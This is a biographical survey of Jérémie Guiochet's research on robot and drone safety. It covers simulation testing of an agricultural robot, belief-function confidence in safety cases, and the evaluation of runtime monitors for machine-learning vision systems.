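In a field trial, a person watches the robot and decides whether it has behaved properly. The researchers needed a program to do this for hundreds of tests, but Naïo had no written definition of correct behaviour. They agreed on eight checks and used five of them to judge the tests. Those five covered the number of manoeuvres in a turn, the order of the rows, collisions, leaving the field and stopping safely after an error.

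The LAAS researchers generated 80 simulated fields and ran each mission five times. The 400 runs took about 24 hours, and 192 of them (48%) failed. About three-quarters of the failed runs involved a problem with a U-turn. Meanwhile, Naïo tested the same software in real fields, and the LAAS researchers did not see Naïo's results until they had analysed their own.

| Problem | Field tests | Simulation |
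|---|---|---|
| U-turns leave the robot badly placed for the next row | Found | Found |
| U-turns take more space than allowed | Missed | Found |
| Robot steers badly after losing sight of a row | Found | Found |
| Robot is slow to line up at the start of a row | Found | Found after the researchers revised a check |
| Cameras see one stake as two | Found | Missed |
| Robot skids and stops outside the field | Found | Missed |
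| Robot stops too late after an error | Not seen | False alarm caused by the simulator's code |
| Robot speeds up too much downhill | Not seen | False alarm caused by simplified physics |

The U-turn problem was serious enough for Naïo to rewrite that function from scratch. It had not appeared in the single virtual test, but varied tests in the same simulator revealed it easily. The stake problem did not appear in simulation because the simulated images were too clear, and the skidding problem did not appear because the simulator left out friction with the ground. The researchers could not determine whether a ninth problem, in which the robot failed to notice the end of a row, was the same in both kinds of test. They also could not review every failed run with Naïo, so some failures may have had other causes.

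Simulation therefore found the most important fault but could not replace field trials. The study covered one robot from a small company, and its success rate may not apply to other machines.

### Repeated runs and varied worlds

In 23 of the 80 fields, Oz passed some of its five runs and failed others, although the world and the mission were identical. As in the earlier rover experiment, small differences in execution can change the outcome. A single successful run therefore does not show that a robot can handle a situation reliably or that a repair has removed a fault.

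Repeated runs also take time that could be spent testing new situations. Robert, Guiochet and Waeselynck examined this trade-off in *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* (2020), again using Oz. They found that varying the test worlds triggered faults more efficiently than repeating the same test. They limited this conclusion to their case study but proposed using their experimental method on other robots.

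The generator for Oz was custom software. In *TAF* (2021), Robert, Guiochet, Waeselynck and Luca Sartori replaced this approach with a general tool, the Testing Automation Framework. The user describes the data and its constraints in a file. TAF then uses random sampling to vary the tests and a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, to keep them valid. The paper's examples include crop fields, images and a population of taxpayers. The team continued to develop the tool, and Bouziat, Guiochet and colleagues documented version 2.0 in *TAF User Manual* (2025).

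### How much confidence a safety case deserves

Hazard tables, test results and proofs about monitors are evidence for the argument in a safety case. Engineers often draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top and branches into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. The diagram shows what supports each claim but not how strong that support is.

Do Hoang (2015), in *Analyse et justification de la sécurité de systèmes robotiques en interaction physique*, faced this problem with MIRAS, the motorised walking frame. The team could estimate the risks of the clinical-trial version only in verbal levels and could not estimate those of the final version at all, so she built a safety case for the final version. She then converted its argument into a network to calculate overall confidence and find which pieces of evidence affected it most. Guiochet, Do Hoang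 and Mohamed Kaâniche described their model in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015).

The model defines confidence with belief functions, which come from Dempster–Shafer theory. They divide a total of 1 among belief that a claim is true, disbelief (belief that it is false) and uncertainty. A single probability of 0.5 may mean that strong evidence points equally in both directions or that there is no evidence. Belief functions distinguish these cases by assigning 0.5 to belief and 0.5 to disbelief in the first, and 1 to uncertainty in the second.

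Guiochet developed the approach with Rui Wang, Gilles Motet and Walter Schön in *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* (2016), which distinguishes three types of inference by their effect on confidence. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* explains that several premises may be complementary or redundant. The standard calculation for independent evidence shows why this matters. If a claim is true only when two premises are both true, and *b*, *d* and *u* stand for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, then:

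*b* = *b*₁ × *b*₂

*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)

*u* = 1 − *b* − *d*

Suppose a safety argument claims that a monitor will keep a robot out of a forbidden area, on the premises that its rules are correct and its position sensor is accurate. An expert assigns the first premise 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the second 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Because both premises have to hold, belief in the claim is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, lower than for either premise. Disbelief is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which leaves 0.25 for uncertainty.

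If either premise were enough by itself, as with two independent safety devices, the same figures would give 0.94 belief, 0.01 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty. The result depends heavily on whether the analyst has understood how the premises relate, and also on whether they are independent. Two sets of tests may look like separate evidence but both be wrong because they rely on the same faulty simulator.

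### Numbers from experts

People have to supply the initial figures, but few engineers can say whether their belief in a test report is 0.7 or 0.8. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (2017), Wang, Guiochet and Motet instead asked experts what they decided about each basic claim and how confident they were in that decision. A formula converted the answers into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The separate question about confidence matters because an expert may lean towards accepting a claim on very little evidence.

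Wang and colleagues surveyed safety experts but described the result as only preliminary validation. Critics of quantitative confidence methods in general have shown that some of these methods can produce implausible results, and have called for more validation before anyone relies on them to approve critical systems.

Guiochet continued this work with Yassir Idmessaoud and Didier Dubois, a specialist in the mathematics of uncertainty. In *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* (2021), they refined the model and the way of questioning experts. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, presented a further version of the numerical method alongside a purely qualitative one, for which they adapted both the questions and the calculation.

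The alternative uses qualitative capacities, which express support as ordered levels, such as low, medium and high, instead of numbers. The calculations take the lower or higher of two levels where the numerical method would multiply or add. If a claim needs two premises, one with high support and one with medium, the claim has medium support. Experts no longer have to give estimates more precise than their knowledge allows, but the levels cannot show how small doubts accumulate. Ten necessary premises with 0.9 belief each give a claim only about 0.35 belief in the numerical method, while ten with high support still give it high support in the qualitative one.

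## Machine learning in critical systems and his current role, 2021–2026

From 2021, Guiochet published a series of papers on robots that use machine learning to interpret camera images. He worked mainly with Joris Guérin, who was at LAAS and later at the French research institute IRD, and Kevin Delmas of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre. One of their first cases was a drone that has to land in a city after losing navigation.

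In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet analysed MEDIDELIVERY, a drone for carrying small emergency equipment, such as a defibrillator, over a city. The drone weighs up to 7 kg, measures about a metre across and flies at about 120 metres. They rated the possible accidents on the ground from 1 (negligible) to 5 (several deaths). Hitting a person scored 4, and causing an accident with vehicles on a road scored 5. A parachute lowers the score for hitting a person to 2, but the score for a road accident stays at 5 because even a slowly falling drone can cause a fatal crash on a busy road.

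The guidelines for approving such flights recognised three ways to reduce the risk on the ground: keeping the route away from people, softening the impact and having an emergency plan. None was enough for MEDIDELIVERY. Guerin and colleagues therefore proposed requirements for a new version of the first, in which the drone finds a safe landing area during the flight. The drone would have to avoid roads in all cases and allow for the parachute's drift. It would probably need a neural network to find such an area with its own camera.

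### Why a vision network needs a different monitor

SMOF's monitors apply rules to measured quantities, such as the laser-measured distance to an obstacle. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues explain why this fails for a car that must stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car almost useless. A camera image contains the necessary information, but nobody can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian or a vehicle from its pixels.

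A neural network learns such a rule from labelled examples and stores it as a large set of numbers, so engineers have no specification to check it against. They also can't easily trace why it gave a particular answer or test it on every possible image, and it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The monitor has to check individual predictions while the system is running.

### Checking a landing site twice

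In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet built a landing system with such a monitor and tested it on 70 aerial images of cities. A network assigns every pixel to one of eight categories, including road, building, tree and person. The software discards any spot with a road, building or car within a safety radius and ranks the others. Low vegetation ranks best, and trees rank worst of the permitted categories because they may hide something underneath. The software permits people in the landing area because the drone comes down by parachute.

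The monitor checks the best site first and moves to the next if it rejects that one. If it rejects every site, the drone opens its parachute where it is.

The landing system uses a smaller version of each image because processing a whole image at full resolution takes about a minute. The simplest of the three monitoring methods runs the same network at full resolution on just the small patch around each site. A second method also checks for pixels that might belong to either a safe or an unsafe category. A third runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off to measure how much its answers vary.

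On unaltered images, the closer look rejected 82% of the unsafe sites and about 10% of the safe ones, and added about two seconds per image. Adding the repeated runs took more than 30 seconds and made almost no difference. The researchers also scored the hazard of the final landing site from 0 to 1. The landing system alone reduced this score by an average of 0.50 compared with opening the parachute on the spot, and the closer look reduced it by a further 0.14.

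Simulated motion blur nearly removed the monitor's benefit. The monitor rejected 94% of the unsafe sites but also half of the safe ones, and the further reduction fell to 0.03. Guerin and colleagues concluded that existing monitors were not yet robust enough to ensure the safety of critical systems. Their best monitor used the same network as the landing system, so a flaw in that network's training could affect both.

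### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much of the research on these monitors aimed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training data. The reasoning was that a network works well on familiar data and badly on anything else. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas, Guiochet and his LAAS colleague Raul Sena Ferreira argued that monitors should instead be judged by how well they catch the network's errors. The team presented the paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2023.

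They defined a network's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

*D*<sub>f</sub> = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x* and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer. An ideal monitor accepts every input inside this scope and rejects every input outside it. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, by contrast, would reject an unfamiliar image that the network classifies correctly, which makes the system less available. It would also accept a familiar image that the network gets wrong, which is dangerous.

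Their other objection was that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. One network classified 94% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly. As the researchers brightened the photographs in steps, its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Any cutoff for calling the images "out of distribution" is a matter of choice. Errors, however, are clearly defined, and researchers can count them in any correctly labelled test set.

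The team tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs could still be a good practical substitute for detecting errors. They combined each of three standard image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar data: three with objects the network had never learned to name, three with degraded images, and three with adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. Using two networks, they ran 54 tests.

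The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector of them. In most tests with unknown objects, the most favourable case, it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were degraded or adversarial, and it also rejected many correct answers. Every missed error comes from a familiar image, so the share missed depends on the mix of images and could be much larger where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

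The team then compared six real monitors. The monitors' relative performance changed when the team counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar inputs detected, so a designer who relied on the usual tests might choose the wrong one.

The argument also led to a small improvement in how to build a monitor. A monitor called Outside-the-Box records the range of values that training images produce inside the network, and rejects an input whose values fall outside that range. Including training images that the network misclassifies widens the range. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. The team tested this only on Outside-the-Box.

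### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Counting errors treats them all alike, although misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is much worse than confusing two similar speed limits. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can take such differences into account:

- Safety gain: how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
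- Residual hazard: how far the monitored system still falls short of one whose predictions are always correct.
- Availability cost: how much of its mission the system loses because of the monitor.

To calculate them, the evaluator defines two scores for what follows a prediction, a safety return *S* and a mission return *M*. The measures are average differences over the test data:

Safety gain = average of (*S* with monitor − *S* without monitor)

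Residual hazard = average of (*S* with perfect predictions − *S* with monitor)

Availability cost = average of (*M* without monitor − *M* with monitor)

The first two add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest version, each accepted error costs one unit of safety and each rejected correct answer costs one unit of availability. Suppose that a network makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

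| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right predictions | 70 | 10 (availability cost 0.10) |
| 20 wrong predictions | 5 (residual hazard 0.05) | 15 (safety gain 0.15) |

The monitor removes three-quarters of the hazard but also rejects an eighth of the correct predictions. A monitor that rejected every prediction would have a safety gain of 0.20 and no residual hazard, but an availability cost of 0.80. SMOF handled the same conflict between safety and availability by requiring permissiveness, though its result was a proof about a model rather than a measurement on test data.

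A monitor can look good or bad depending on the choice of returns. In one experiment, a simulated car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults. When they counted detection errors in individual images, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they assessed what happened to the car, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and had an availability cost of 0.80. Each run ended as soon as the car braked, so one false alarm could eliminate all the driving that would have followed.

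For the landing drone, a false alarm can also be dangerous, because rejecting a good site may leave only worse ones. For this reason, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard when judged by where the drone would actually land, compared with about 80% when judged by the unsafe sites it rejected.

### Where to set the alarm

Most monitors give each prediction a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which the monitor rejects a prediction. Researchers often avoided this choice by averaging a monitor's performance over many thresholds. A good average suggests that a suitable threshold exists but doesn't show how to find it.

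Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study that Guiochet and Guérin co-wrote, tested 24 monitors against nine threats, such as blur, unknown objects and adversarial attacks. They set each threshold using four different collections of images:

- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
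- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

Knowing the threat in advance gave the best results. Adding the other eight threats made the results worse, apparently because the relevant examples became a small part of a very varied collection. With those eight included, also including the actual threat made no significant difference.

If engineers don't know the threat, the study recommends using ordinary images only and choosing the threshold with the highest g-mean:

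g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct predictions accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, but it can still do well on the more common F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified. In early trials, thresholds chosen with F1 rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases. The team corrected this by balancing the data. Thresholds chosen with the corrected F1 score caught more errors than those chosen with the g-mean but raised more false alarms. Adding other threats did help with this score, but the results were no better overall than those from ordinary images and the g-mean.

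These results are a problem for anyone who wants a monitor to protect against unforeseen threats. Engineers who had examples of a threat would normally use them to train the network. Dang and colleagues warned that earlier evaluations may not represent real use, because many had assumed that such examples were available. They suggested tuning monitors to narrower groups of threats, which engineers would have to identify through a rigorous safety analysis. This would still require hazard analysis, the subject of Guiochet's earliest work.

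### What the survey found missing

Ferreira and colleagues, including Guiochet and Waeselynck, reached a similar conclusion about the whole field in their survey, published in *Computational Intelligence* in 2025. Most researchers had concentrated on detecting unsafe predictions. Far fewer had studied how to derive a monitor's requirements from a hazard analysis or what the system should do after an alarm. Handing control to a human driver is dangerous when there is little time to react, and emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway.

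Published experiments on detection methods used different tests and gave conflicting results, so the survey does not name a best method. It recommends combining methods and developing common benchmarks. Monitors must also run fast enough on the limited computers inside vehicles and robots. To certify a vision system and its monitor, engineers would have to establish how its errors affect the safety of the whole machine, which the survey describes as an unsolved problem.

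### Three monitors for a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried combining monitors for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. Mathieu Dario and Florent Chenevier work at Thales, the French aerospace and defence company, and their co-authors were Delmas, Guérin and Guiochet. They divided monitors into three types:

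- An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is working under the conditions for which engineers designed it. Here it compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. Here it measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity).
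- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or output. Here it used a version of the box method, built only from correct detections as the 2022 paper had recommended.

The team trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on synthetic images from the public LARD collection. They removed the 36% of the 12,212 training images that fell outside the permitted approach path. They tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made an error on about 20% of the images, under a stricter standard than usual for how closely it had to locate the runway.

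| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, about twice as many as any one of them alone. They also needlessly rejected 31% of all images, or about 39% of those the detector got right.

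In the same table, the operational design domain monitor rejected about 21% of the images and caught 23% of the errors, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% and caught 20%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught almost as many errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor also caught 20% of the errors but rejected only 11% of the images. For ordinary images, these results support the earlier argument that an unusual input is a poor sign of a wrong answer.

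The result was different when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only about 6%. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues therefore recommended filtering out clearly abnormal images first and then looking for signs of error in the network. They considered availability still too low for safety-critical systems.

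### Robot skills and the TRUST team

Guiochet has also worked with Charles Lesire of ONERA on robots whose software consists of reusable skills, such as moving to a given place. His laboratory page, *Jérémie Guiochet*, lists a joint journal article from 2022 on designing dependable robots in this way and a conference paper from the same year on how skills can fail. With Pierre Malafosse and Alexandre Albore, they then published a 2024 account of lessons learnt, a 2025 empirical study and, in 2026, *Robust Skill Execution for Autonomous Robots*. Guiochet has also continued to work on testing, and in 2026 he and Waeselynck co-wrote a report on generating tests for software that combines several sources of location data.

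Guiochet, now a professor, does this research in TRUST, the LAAS team on trustworthy systems. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Trustworthy systems*, the laboratory created TRUST in July 2024 by merging TSF with two other teams, ISI and Vertics. The team's six research themes are critical autonomous systems, trustworthy AI, security and privacy, real-time computing, system assurance, and algorithms and formal methods.
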